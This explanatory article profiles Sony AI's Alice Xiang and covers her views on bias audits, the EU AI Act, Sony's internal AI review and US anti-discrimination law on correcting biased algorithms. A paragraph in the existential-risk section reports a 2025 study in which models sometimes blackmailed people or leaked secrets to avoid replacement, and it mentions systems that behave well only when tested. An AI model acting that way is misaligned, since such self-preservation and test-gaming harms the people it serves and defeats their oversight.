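# Alice Xiang on AI regulation and governance

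## Who is Alice Xiang, and where does she speak about AI policy?

Alice Xiang is a lawyer and statistician who heads AI governance at Sony and leads a research team at Sony AI, the group's AI research division. She studies algorithmic bias and the law that applies to it. Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how well or how favourably an automated system treats different groups of people. Her main policy argument is that anti-discrimination and privacy rules can stop developers from finding and correcting bias in their own systems.

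She has made that case at length in law reviews and research papers. She has said little directly about particular laws, including the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk.

### Career

Xiang studied economics and statistics at Harvard and development economics at Oxford, then joined a technology company as a data scientist. In 2014 she was building her first commercial machine-learning model there. She recalled in *Sights on AI* (2024), a Sony AI career interview, that she knew her data had biases and left some people out, but had no guidelines and no systematic way to find or fix the problems. This worried her partly because she had felt shut out herself, as a Chinese American who grew up in mostly white areas of the United States and then entered male-dominated fields. She did not want to build something that would shut others out in the same way.

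Because of that experience, she went to Yale Law School to learn how policy could put guardrails around new technology. She has since worked as legal counsel to technology companies and on machine-learning models.

Her first job in AI ethics was at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups. She ran its research on fairness, transparency and accountability, and found that the problem she had run into in 2014 was common. Companies that wanted to test their models for bias lacked suitable data. Academic researchers kept reusing the same few datasets, whose makers had often gathered them without proper consent. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), she called this a catch-22, because anyone trying to make a model more ethical by measuring its bias had to rely on unethically sourced data. Much of her later research starts from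 that observation, including FHIBE, a public set of consensually collected images that Sony AI released in 2025 for testing bias. She was also a visiting scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where she taught a course on algorithmic fairness, causal inference and the law.

Sony adopted AI ethics guidelines in 2018 and announced at the end of 2020 that it would screen all its AI products for ethical risks. Xiang says her research lab there started in 2020. *Launching our AI Ethics Research Flagship* (Sony AI, 2021), an essay published under her name, announced the lab publicly in May 2021. Her role soon grew to include compliance as well as research. She now runs the office that checks AI work across the group, and business and research teams send it fairness assessments of their models. She therefore sees whether product teams can use the methods she publishes for measuring bias. She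 considers this closeness to product teams an advantage because it makes it easier to turn research findings into company guidance.

Xiang's position at Sony can limit what outside readers learn about the company's ethics work. Vanian (2021) reported in the Fortune article *Sony believes this is key for its A.I. future* that Sony was still debating how much of this internal work to disclose. Xiang said she did not want to have to "point a finger at someone" in public over an unethical product. The issue was prominent that year because Google had recently ousted the researcher Timnit Gebru after she wrote a paper critical of large language models. Xiang told Vanian that Sony was acting early and voluntarily, and that it saw ethics as necessary for staying competitive. Both remarks are relevant to her writing on regulation, because she is an independent-minded scholar who publishes in law reviews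 and also an officer of a company bound by AI rules.

In July 2026 she was Global Head of AI Governance for the whole group and Lead Research Scientist in its research division, according to AI Magazine's *The AI Interview* (2026). Sony AI's profile page, *Alice Xiang*, adds the rank of vice president. Older pages call her Global Head of AI Ethics, a title Sony AI still used in December 2025. The lab's early work dealt mostly with bias in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, but Sony AI now describes its focus as responsible AI for the creative industries and the protection of creators' rights.

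### Where she sets out her views

Xiang makes her full argument in her law-review articles. *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, published in the Tennessee Law Review in 2021, examines whether the law would permit the methods computer scientists propose for reducing bias. *Being 'Seen' vs. 'Mis-Seen'*, published in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology in 2023, discusses the conflict between privacy and fairness in computer vision. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' page, *Alice Xiang*, also lists work by her in the University of Chicago Law Review and the Yale Law Journal.

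She has written more papers on machine learning, nearly all of them with colleagues. They seldom discuss statutes, but they are useful for policy because they provide evidence about how developers work. A 2021 paper examined why people who test for bias in industry often cannot get the demographic data they think they need. A 2024 paper used interviews with 30 people who build datasets to list the difficulties of making a fair one.

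She has written op-eds for a general audience in TIME and Fortune. The TIME piece, *Are We Entering the Age of Data Nihilism?* (May 2026), is the most openly political thing she has published. She uses "data nihilism" to mean the belief that personal data has lost its value to the people who produce it because they have lost control of it. She accuses regulators in the United States, Japan and India of tacitly endorsing careless data collection to speed up national AI development. Although she complains that privacy law gets in the way of testing for bias, the op-ed makes clear that she does not want less data protection.

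In interviews, Xiang gives shorter answers to a wider range of questions. She told Dezeen, a design magazine, that people often ask her whether her job is to prevent killer robots, but that she worries more about "invisible harms", such as biased systems in hiring, healthcare and policing. IEEE Spectrum's *Why rip off creatives if generative AI can play fair* partly covers new AI regulation. One main topic of her podcast conversation with Charrington, *Privacy vs Fairness in Computer Vision with Alice Xiang*, is how data privacy laws affect AI. She also discussed the need for legal protection against biased products there.

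### Talks, awards and testimony

Xiang's earliest policy talk on record is a 2020 keynote at Fair AI in Finance, a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The talk had the same title as the Tennessee article that followed, *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*. The topic suited a finance workshop because lenders work under some of the oldest anti-discrimination rules that apply to automated decisions.

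In 2022 she was a General Chair of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists present research on those subjects. She was an organiser, so the role is better evidence of her standing in the field than of her opinions. On 9 February 2023 she sat on a panel in France about whether AI is condemned to be biased, according to World AI Cannes' speaker page, *Alice Xiang*.

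Xiang's appearance most directly about regulation was on 5 April 2023, when she returned to the Partnership on AI for a conversation with its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, open only to member organisations. They discussed how Sony deals with AI policies as they emerge in different regions. Sony operates in Asia, Europe and the Americas, so it has to satisfy several sets of rules at once. Xiang raised the same difficulty in her 2024 career interview, where she named interoperability, or whether different jurisdictions' rules can work together, among the new challenges that rapid policymaking had created.

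In February 2025 the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gave her one of its Privacy Papers for Policymakers awards for an essay published in the journal Dædalus in winter 2024. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* argues that AI works like a mirror, reflecting both a society's patterns, just and unjust, and the outlook of the people who build the technology. Sony AI (2025) says the prize recognizes privacy scholarship relevant to the US Congress, federal agencies and data protection authorities abroad. The judges were academics, advocates and privacy professionals from industry, so the award is evidence that specialists thought policymakers should read her work, but not that any policymaker acted on it.

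Her other honours are mostly for research. She was named one of the 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics in 2021, and in December 2025 the journal Nature named her one of its "Ones to Watch" for 2026, which Sony AI (2025) attributes to her leadership of the FHIBE project.

Xiang was one of three keynote speakers at a University of Texas at Austin symposium on machine learning, responsible AI and robotics on 3 and 4 March 2026. Sony AI's *Advancing AI* (2026) had announced a talk on how responsible AI changes as autonomous agents appear, but the university's report mentions only what she said about FHIBE. A week later she was the guest on an MIT Sloan Management Review podcast episode, *An Industry Benchmark for Data Fairness* (2026). The episode summary presents governance, more than drafting principles, as the hard part of AI ethics now. Sony AI also ran a session at the India AI Impact Summit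 in February 2026, but her colleague Shruti Nagpal moderated it.

There is no known testimony by Xiang to a legislature, and her Sony AI profile mentions neither testimony nor official consultations. She may still have contributed to consultations, since a company usually responds to them in its own name.

### The basic terms, in one loan decision

Her argument depends on a few terms from statistics and US law, and a bank loan can illustrate all of them. Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans to predict who will repay. The model uses income, postcode and credit history, and the bank lends to anyone whose score clears a cut-off. Out of 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, 800 in each group would repay a loan. The model approves 720 of those 800 white applicants and 560 of those 800 Black applicants. It therefore rejects 10 per cent of the white applicants who would repay and 30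 per cent of the Black applicants who would, a gap known as algorithmic bias.

The numbers here are invented, but the mechanism is familiar. In written testimony to the US House Financial Services Committee, Turner Lee (2019) traced such bias to unrepresentative or incomplete training data and to flawed information that reflects historical inequalities. For instance, a bank that rarely lent in Black neighbourhoods has few records from which a model could learn who repays there.

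Race, like sex and age, is a protected attribute, meaning that anti-discrimination law forbids unfair treatment based on it. The bank might try to solve its problem by deleting race from the data. In a segregated city this does not help much, because postcode is correlated with race and the model can recover much of the same pattern from it. Postcode is then a proxy, a variable that is not itself a protected attribute but is correlated with one.

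To discover the gap, the bank needs a bias audit, a test of whether a system's errors or outcomes differ between groups. The auditor sorts applicants by race, calculates the error rate for each group and compares the results. The arithmetic is trivial. But it requires the race of every applicant, which is exactly the column the bank deleted. (Real lenders have a further difficulty, since they never learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid.)

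The auditor must also decide which difference between groups to measure. In her 2021 essay for Sony AI, Xiang traced much of the research on algorithmic fairness to a 2016 article by the news organisation ProPublica about software that predicts reoffending. ProPublica found that the software wrongly labelled African American defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants. In the debate that followed, researchers proved that some common measures of fairness are incompatible.

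The loan model shows how that can happen. Suppose 800 of the white applicants would repay but only 600 of the Black applicants would, and that in both groups the model approves 90 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not. The error rates are now equal, yet about 5 per cent of the white borrowers who get a loan will default (40 of 760), compared with about 13 per cent of the Black borrowers (80 of 620). As long as repayment rates differ, no model that approves some good borrowers and some bad ones can equalise both the error rates and the default rates. Xiang concluded from this history that there is "no silver bullet".

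Bias mitigation means changing a system's data, training or outputs to reduce such differences. The bank could collect more records from Black borrowers, make errors about them count more during training, or leave the model alone and lower the cut-off score for Black applicants.

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking practice burdens one group more than another without sufficient justification. As Turner Lee pointed out, an algorithm can have such an effect even when its programmer never meant to discriminate. The original loan model, which doesn't use race as an input, is open to a complaint of disparate impact. The lower cut-off would reduce that impact, but only by treating applicants differently according to race, which looks like disparate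 treatment.

Xiang's central claim is that developers cannot audit a system for bias, or mitigate the bias they find, without considering people's demographic groups, yet privacy and anti-discrimination law make that information hard to collect and use. She wants audits that work alongside strong privacy protection, and she thinks neither lawyers nor engineers can design them alone.

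## What does she ask of governments and companies?

Xiang expects regulation to make AI companies more careful, but she has rarely told governments what their rules should contain. She is more specific about companies, and wants them to consider ethics before they collect any data and to stop leaving legal questions to engineers.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. High-risk systems, such as a model that decides who gets a bank loan, are legal but carry the heaviest duties. These include risk management, human oversight and data governance, which means checking that the data behind a system is suitable. Companies that run limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The Act places no new duties on most other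 software.

Xiang's fullest known comment on the Act appeared in Dezeen's *Rise of AI could see "a lot of people living as second-class citizens"* (2023), while lawmakers were still negotiating it. The reporter summarises her as expecting the Act to play a crucial role in changing how companies build AI, much as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, did for data privacy.

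She also thought regulation was limited by how quickly AI develops and by countries' disagreement over what ethical AI is. "There's not really one singular conception of ethics," she said. People in a few countries build systems that the whole world uses, and she thought they were unlikely to foresee all the harm those systems would do elsewhere. This is hard for any legislature to fix, because a law can make a company test for harms it knows about but can't easily make its staff think of the others.

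The Act's history supports her point about speed. The European Commission proposed it in 2021 with rules for particular uses of AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, Parliament and the member states' governments then added a chapter on general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. The law was published in July 2024. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for new general-purpose models followed that August.

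The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them weeks beforehand. Parliament approved the change in mid-June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. Standalone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to Mills' *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026), and those built into regulated products have until August 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. The amendments also simplify obligations for smaller organisations and add restrictions on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse material, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, a November 2026 commentary by the research project ALFIE.

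The postponed duties matter most for algorithmic bias because they cover systems used in hiring, lending and policing, so it is too early to know whether the Act will do for bias what the GDPR did for privacy. However, the duties remain in the Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendments are "more cosmetic than real". If the amendments are mostly cosmetic, Xiang's forecast could still prove right, but later than she predicted. Xiang has made no known public comment on the delay.

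In December 2024 she told Sony AI that policymaking had turned considering ethics during development from a "nice-to-have" into a requirement for companies. In the same interview she raised the problem of interoperability between different countries' rules, which also complicated her own FHIBE project. Her team collected images of people around the world and needed a consent process that would work in every country, although people's rights over their data differ between jurisdictions. She described this to AIhub as a very complex regulatory landscape. As far as is known, she has not said how governments should align their rules.

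### The United States and self-governance

In 2023, Dezeen paraphrased Xiang as saying that companies were largely governing themselves, with varying rigour, because comprehensive government oversight was missing. Some had whole ethics teams, while others left decisions to individual developers. Xiang called the result "very much a mixed bag". She was speaking about the industry in general, but her description fits the United States, which had no comprehensive federal AI law then and still has none.

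Xiang discussed US regulatory activity and the EU AI Act with the podcast host Charrington in July 2023. In an April 2024 Fortune op-ed, *Rihanna's 'Fenty effect' could teach AI developers about inclusivity and fighting bias*, she cited the Act and President Biden's executive order on AI as signs of a growing push against algorithmic discrimination, but did not assess either one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. She has no known public position on any particular US bill.

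The op-ed is more useful on what any such rule should require companies to test for. Developers who check image systems for racial bias usually compare light skin with dark skin. Most use the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six shades and began as a way to describe how white people tan or burn. Xiang's team added a second dimension, from red to yellow, and found that models were less accurate for people with darker or yellower skin. A company could find no gap between light and dark skin and still sell a product that works badly for many East Asians. A law that only required "a bias audit" would not prevent this. Xiang argued that the new scale makes audits more thorough, but didn't ask regulators to require it.

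Her tone towards governments has since become sharper. Her clearest policy argument in her TIME op-ed of May 2026 is that regulators condone careless data collection, which criticizes what governments tolerate more than it proposes a new law. Yet in an interview published around July, AI Magazine (2026) reported that she was certain pressure for responsibly sourced data would grow as regulation tightened. These statements are hard to reconcile, especially as the EU had just delayed its own rules. She may expect courts and public opinion to add pressure even where regulators are lenient, but she has not explained this.

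### What companies should do

Xiang mainly demands that companies deal with ethics at the start of development. She told IEEE Spectrum that when Sony evaluates its own AI, many problems turn out to be very hard to address at the end. Consent is the clearest case. A developer can sometimes retrain or adjust a finished model that makes too many errors for one group, but no adjustment will change the fact that people in the training images never agreed to be there. As she put it to AIhub, developers "really have to start at the data layer".

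Xiang wants companies to spend more time and money on data collection. This would require them to change which work they reward. She said researchers often see data collection as a thankless task and a smaller scientific contribution than a better algorithm.

She compares AI unfavourably with civil engineering, where people have a long tradition of thinking about safety before they build. In her interview with Dezeen, she said AI has a "fast-and-loose culture" because the technology is new and because most of it has no physical form, which makes its harms seem less severe. She hoped the field had reached a "growing-up point".

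The comparison is helpful but limited, because civil engineers have more than a careful culture. They work under building codes and often need a licence, and an inspector can check a bridge against a published standard. Xiang did not call for licences in the interview. In her 2021 essay for Sony AI, she wrote that no simple checklist would capture every ethical concern about AI and that no set of tools could certify a system as completely ethical. She argued that people in established fields can apply decades of research, whereas AI ethics still needs researchers to work closely with product teams. If she is right, an AI inspector would have much less to check against than a building inspector. Regulators could still require tests for specific known failures, but passing them would not show that a product was harmless.

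Without settled standards, she says, developers often have to solve complicated legal and ethical problems themselves, though most trained in computer science or electrical engineering. "This is not really what they signed up to do," she told Dezeen. She made a similar point to IEEE Spectrum about AI researchers, whose university courses did not necessarily cover consent, privacy or intellectual property. Her argument implies that companies need people with other training to share these decisions, as lawyers, policy specialists and engineers do on her team at Sony.

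She also thinks some problems have no good technical fix yet. In 2015 Google's Photos app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and Google responded by stopping the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. Eight years later Xiang said the industry still had no systematic solution to such failures. For certain areas, she said, "there are things that AI maybe should not be delving into at the moment", but she didn't say which. The remark resembles the AI Act's list of banned uses, though she hedged it, tied it to AI's current abilities and did not ask for a legal ban. She has set one such limit herself, in FHIBE's terms of use, which forbid anyone to train race or gender classifiers on its images.

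### How Sony reviews its own AI

Sony's internal review is an example of her advice in practice. Nikkei's *Is that artificial intelligence ethical?* (2020) reported that the screening Sony announced that year would run from development until after launch. If the company found a product ethically deficient, it would improve the product or halt development. The products covered included Aibo, a robotic dog that can recognise up to 100 faces.

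Sony Group later described the process in slides on the website of Japan's Cabinet Office. The company set up an ethics committee in 2019 and decided that year to assess every AI-related product. The assessments began in 2021 in its electronics business, and Sony carried out more than 100 in 2022. It planned to extend them to finance and entertainment.

Sony made the ethics assessment part of the quality-management system that its electronics products already go through. From planning through development to sale, staff check each product against Sony's ethics guidelines, which include fairness, privacy and transparency. They coordinate this with existing checks on legal compliance, security and human rights. Sony trains assessors within its business units. The ethics committee considers in advance whether a use of AI fits the guidelines and makes recommendations.

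This is a sensible design, because a product team cannot easily skip a check that is part of ordinary quality control. It also gives engineers somewhere to send the legal questions that Xiang says they should not have to answer alone. To check fairness, teams can now test image models on FHIBE, a dataset Sony released internally before publishing it. Xiang told AIhub that a number of teams had used it to look for bias, and that the results were appearing in the assessments her office receives.

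Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the process is. Sony's chief executive appoints the chair of the ethics committee, who appoints its members. The company takes advice from outside experts, but they don't appear to have a vote. The slides give the number of assessments but not how many products Sony changed or abandoned as a result. Xiang acknowledged to Vanian in 2021 that the reviews could in theory lead Sony to drop products, but she was reluctant to name any. A company might reasonably keep an unreleased product secret, but the public then can't tell whether the reviews approved everything or stopped several bad products.

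### Do her proposals suit Sony?

Xiang is an executive at Sony, which has a large stake in the rules she discusses. Sony sells image sensors, including one that processes images with AI. It tested that sensor in Rome to monitor parking spaces and help protect pedestrians. Sony also owns music, films and games, and about half its business was in content creation when she spoke to IEEE Spectrum.

Her views on training data suit the content business. Sony Music wrote to hundreds of AI companies demanding to know whether they had trained on its music, according to IBC365. Xiang wants developers to get consent and pay for data, which would strengthen Sony's position in such disputes. On its page about AI for creators, Sony AI also criticises systems that use creators' work unless the creators opt out. Stricter data rules would probably hurt Sony less than many rivals, because it already owns a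 large catalogue.

She calls for rules that work together across borders, which would help any multinational. The sensor business would gain if the law made it easier to test for bias, since a camera system that misses some pedestrians is a commercial problem as well as an ethical one. She makes the business case openly, telling AI Magazine that ethical data practices "reduce regulatory and legal risk" and improve models.

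Some of what she recommends is expensive for Sony, though. FHIBE took three years and the work of researchers, engineers, lawyers, privacy specialists and quality-assurance staff, and Sony then made it available to competitors. Legal protection against biased products, which she has also discussed, would expose Sony to claims over its cameras and sensors. Sony also uses generative AI. Wccftech reported in *Sony Becomes Biggest Publisher to Openly Embrace AI in Game Development* (2026) that Sony Pictures had invested more than $50 million in AI, and The Stack described a generative AI pilot with the entertainment company Bandai Namco in *Sony touts new Mockingbird tooling*. Strict consent rules would apply to the models Sony buys or builds as well as to those of its opponents in copyright disputes.

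Xiang's concerns about bias and the shortage of ethical test data predate her job at Sony, so her case for better bias audits owes little to the company. Her lab's emphasis on creators' rights is more recent and closely matches Sony's commercial position. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, but it gives readers more reason to look for independent support. Outside evidence would help most in assessing her trust in internal review, and Sony could supply some by publishing how often its assessments change a product.

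### Present harms and existential risk

In the spring and summer of 2023, several open letters warned that advanced AI might one day replace or destroy humanity. Without ruling out that risk, Xiang told Dezeen that it should not be the main focus yet. She argued that people would have to make many decisions before that could happen, so they would have many chances to stop. Biased systems were already doing harm, she said, and their victims might never find out or have any recourse, especially if the same systems worked well for people in power. She also thought that society would prevent the long-term harms by "starting in the here and now" with concrete ones.

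Her last reason is the most open to challenge. An auditor can find bias by comparing error rates because a biased model doesn't hide them. People who worry about existential risk fear a system that pursues its own goals against its operators' wishes and behaves well whenever it detects a test. Fixing bias teaches researchers little about preventing that. The many decisions she mentions may not offer much protection either, since competing companies could make them one at a time, with each decision giving AI a little more autonomy for good commercial reasons. Extinction would also be irreversible, whereas a society can compensate people for biased loan decisions. Her argument holds up better for institutions than for technical methods, because a company that has learned to review products before launch, and to halt some of them, is better prepared for either kind of danger.

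Later evidence has made the long-term risk look less speculative than it did in 2023. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave 16 leading models access to email in fictional companies. Models from every developer they tested sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The scenarios were artificial and left the models few alternatives, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is. Meanwhile, present harms have not diminished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June amendments, announced a ban on "nudifier" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people.

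## Could US anti-discrimination law forbid the correction of a biased algorithm?

In her 2021 Tennessee Law Review article, Xiang warned that US courts might allow a biased algorithm and forbid the methods that would correct it. Most methods that reduce bias need protected attributes such as race, yet US courts have become more hostile to decisions that take race into account, even when the purpose is to undo discrimination. No court had ruled on a case about correcting an algorithm when she wrote, so she based her forecast on older cases about schools, employers and housing.

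### Why deleting race does not remove bias

Amazon revealed in 2018 that it had abandoned a program for sorting job applications. It had trained the program on old résumés, labelled by whether Amazon had hired the applicant, and Amazon had hired few women. Although nobody designed the program to consider sex, it marked down graduates of women's colleges, and it counted "women's chess club" against an applicant but "chess club" in their favour.

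Such proxies are hard to remove, because many weak ones can together predict sex or race well, and a machine-learning model can combine hundreds of them. Leaving out sex or race also distorts how the model uses other variables. Xiang imagines a model that predicts which patients will soon die, trained on data in which women die less often than men and also weigh less. If the model has no information about sex, it will exaggerate the importance of weight.

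Sometimes information about race makes a model both fairer and more accurate. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, give the example of a company that predicts which applicants will make good software engineers. Suppose minority students take fewer optional computer science courses because they feel alienated in them. The number of courses then predicts ability poorly for them but well for everyone else. A race-blind model would reject strong minority candidates, but one that includes race can give the course count less weight for them. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that blindness is often a "significantly inferior solution".

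A ban on using race would therefore rule out most ways of correcting a biased model. It also would not reliably stop deliberate discrimination, because a developer can often replace a model that openly uses race with one that makes the same decisions without appearing to use it.

### The housing department's proposed rule

In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed the kind of rule Xiang feared. Under it, a landlord or lender could have defeated a disparate impact claim by showing that its model did not rely on protected attributes or close proxies, and that it predicted credit risk or a similar valid objective. HUD didn't specify how strongly a variable had to correlate with race to be a "close" proxy, or how accurate the model had to be.

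HUD meant to apply a 2015 Supreme Court decision, *Inclusive Communities*, which requires plaintiffs who claim disparate impact in housing to show that the defendant's policy caused the unequal outcome. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, pointed out that HUD had misunderstood causation. A model can cause unequal outcomes by race even if race is not one of its inputs, just as Amazon's program caused unequal outcomes by sex without having sex as an input.

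The final rule of 2020 dropped both the protection and the specific language about algorithms. HUD concluded that it was "premature at this time to more directly address algorithms". According to the Partnership on AI's *Crucial Yet Overlooked*, Xiang's summary of the Tennessee article, HUD had received critical comments, including one from her employer at the time. HUD restored an older disparate impact standard in 2023. The episode still supports her argument, because it shows that a regulator could mistake blindness for fairness.

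### A loan model in court

An invented example shows how the law could favour the biased model. A bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two racial groups, A and B, and 60 applicants in each group would repay. The bank lends to anyone whose credit history is longer than a fixed number of years. This cut-off approves 50 of the 60 who would repay in group A but only 30 of the 60 in group B. Group B's credit histories are shorter because lenders refused many of its members in the past. The bank could lower the cut-off for group B until it approved 50 of the 60 there too, but it would have to use applicants' group membership to do so.

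If rejected applicants from group B sued over the original cut-off, they would claim disparate impact and start by showing the gap. The bank would reply that it has a business need for the cut-off because people with longer histories are more likely to repay. The applicants would then have to propose a less discriminatory method that served the bank equally well.

Xiang expects many claims against algorithms to fail at that point. Developers have already tuned the model to predict past data as accurately as possible, so a change that narrows the gap will usually make it look less accurate. Her argument about context suggests that a model that gave short histories less weight for group B might be both fairer and more accurate. But the applicants would then be asking a judge to impose a race-conscious rule, and in *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court told judges to look for race-neutral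 remedies.

If the bank voluntarily lowers the cut-off for group B, a rejected applicant from group A whose history is long enough to meet that cut-off could sue for disparate treatment. This claim looks much stronger. Ho and Xiang say that separate credit-score cut-offs by race would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending. The bank could therefore lose this case even if it won the one about its biased model.

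The law is less clear if the bank uses race only while building the model. Computer scientists often define disparate treatment as any use of a protected attribute in a decision. Xiang and Raji object that the legal test is whether someone intended to discriminate, and an algorithm has no intent. They add that researchers often equate disparate impact with unequal outcomes, which are only the first step in a claim. Researchers also write as if protected groups were always minorities, although US law protects white people and men on the same terms, and white men brought many of the landmark cases. An engineer who relies on these definitions could abandon a lawful correction or adopt an unlawful one.

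Some researchers hope to avoid the problem by using race during training and removing it before the model makes decisions. Xiang advises against relying on this. Such models can be less accurate and less fair than ones that use race openly, and a judge who objects to race in the model might also object to it in the training data.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

The Supreme Court's best-known ruling on this conflict is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, then found that the results would promote white and Hispanic candidates but no Black ones. It discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. The firefighters who had expected promotion sued, and the Court ruled that the city had committed disparate treatment. It held that an employer could take such a step only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate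 impact.

Xiang thinks some scholars read too much into the case when they conclude that a developer who discovers bias in a finished model cannot legally correct it. The firefighters had spent months and a lot of money preparing for the exam, whereas people rarely make such an effort to supply data to an algorithm. The Court also accepted the city's attempts to make the exam fair before anyone took it, such as assembling a racially balanced panel of assessors. And it may have distrusted New Haven's political motives, a concern that would apply less to a private company.

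Her distinction is weaker for loans than for most algorithms, because people work for years on their credit histories. Still, the bank never promised anyone a particular cut-off. The bank would be safest if it changed the model for future applicants and left existing approvals alone. Xiang found it "very ambiguous" how the Court would view an attempt to correct an algorithm.

### The courts' turn against racial classification

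An old dispute about the purpose of anti-discrimination law underlies these cases. Under the anti-classification principle, the law should forbid decisions that sort people by protected attributes, whatever the purpose. Under the anti-subordination principle, the law should dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that requires taking group membership into account. Lowering the cut-off for group B would satisfy the second principle but violate the first.

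The Supreme Court once gave more weight to anti-subordination. In 1974 it found that schools discriminated against Chinese-speaking pupils by giving them the same lessons in English as everyone else and no extra help. But in 1995 it decided that all racial classifications by government must pass strict scrutiny, its most demanding test. In 2007 it rejected a Seattle plan that used race as a tiebreaker to integrate schools.

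University admissions remained a partial exception. In 2003 the Court struck down a University of Michigan system that gave minority applicants 20 extra points on a 150-point scale, but it allowed the university's law school to consider race as one of many factors without assigning it a number. An algorithm can't follow that distinction the way an admissions officer can, because any preference in an algorithm has to be a number.

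Then, in *Students for Fair Admissions* (2023), the Court struck down the admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Xiang (2024) observed in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* that the Court criticised the universities both for lacking measurable goals and for using implicit quotas. The Court also ruled that race could never count against an applicant. Since places are limited, helping one applicant because of race hurts another, so universities could no longer consider race directly, only what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives.

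Xiang concluded that the ruling left "very little room" for race-conscious measures and that courts could find many methods of bias mitigation illegal. She is right to hedge, because the ruling was about admissions and does not decide what a bank or employer may do under other statutes. But a loan model has no equivalent of the personal essay, so the exception the Court left open would be of little use to a bank.

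### Correcting only what discrimination caused

Xiang proposes using causal inference, a set of statistical methods for estimating what would have happened under different conditions. US statutes generally define discrimination as a decision made "because of" a protected attribute, so judges already ask about causes. Xiang wants them to examine how race affected the outcome rather than whether race appears in the model. Developers could then use race in a model to cancel its effect on the outcome.

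She describes a company whose managers promoted women less often than men with the same reviews, qualifications and experience. The company could model how managers decided about men, then apply that model to the women's records to estimate which women the managers would probably have promoted if they had treated women like men. It would then train its promotion algorithm on the corrected records. Xiang thinks the company could argue that the new algorithm was neutral, because it would use sex to correct the data but would not give women extra points afterwards.

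The bank could use the same reasoning. Its cut-off approves 20 fewer good borrowers in group B than in group A. Suppose it studies old applications and estimates that 14 of those 20 would have had long enough histories if lenders had treated them like members of group A, while the other six have short histories because they are younger. The bank would credit the 14 with the years they lost and approve 44 good borrowers in group B, rather than the 50 it would approve if it equalised the rates. Xiang thinks judges could see equalising rates as illegal racial balancing, whereas a causal method identifies a specific wrong for the bank to correct.

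The reason men and women have different recorded reoffending rates can even reverse which correction is right. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a tool for predicting reoffending that treated men and women differently, because women reoffend less often. But Ho and Xiang point out that if courts had been more lenient towards women, women would have fewer reconvictions for the same behaviour. A separate model for them would then preserve the courts' favouritism.

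A more basic objection is that race may not be the kind of thing that can be a cause. Researchers cannot assign race at random, as they can a drug. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann also argues that race is not a separate trait that could change while the rest of a person's life stayed the same, because its meaning comes from how society treats people.

Xiang replies that researchers should study perceived race at a particular moment. It is hard even to define what would have happened to a female applicant if she had been born male. It is easier to ask whether a company would have hired her if it had believed she was a man, and researchers have tested such questions by sending employers near-identical résumés under different names.

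This reply keeps the method usable but limits what it can measure. The bank could estimate how past loan officers would have treated applicants they perceived as members of group A, but not the effects of segregated housing or worse schools, which shaped people's finances before they applied. This omission matters less legally than ethically, because US law seldom holds a company responsible for discrimination by society in general.

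The estimates would also be open to dispute. Developers must decide which causes are legitimate, for example whether to accept a test score as a fair measure of ability when the test itself may be biased. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, a study of UK law, note that fairness researchers often assume they know the true causal structure, though in practice they rarely do. Xiang sees an advantage in causal methods because they force developers to state their assumptions, which a court can then examine. Even so, a judge strictly committed to anti-classification could reject the bank's correction simply because the bank would have had to sort past applicants by race.

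### The government-contracting cases

Ho and Xiang looked for law that already permits numerical, race-based corrections and found it in government contracting. Some public agencies have treated bids from minority-owned firms as if they were lower, or set a target share of contracts for such firms. Courts have allowed this when the agency had strong evidence of discrimination it had played a part in and tailored the programme to that evidence.

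The same test would determine how large a correction developers should make. Ho and Xiang imagine the University of Michigan finding that its preference for the children of alumni had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points. It could then have defended its 20-point bonus as a remedy. If the bank had to meet this test, it might find that its own refusals explained eight of the 14 shortened histories and other lenders' refusals explained six. It could correct for the eight and approve 38 good borrowers in group B, but it would have trouble justifying a correction for the other six.

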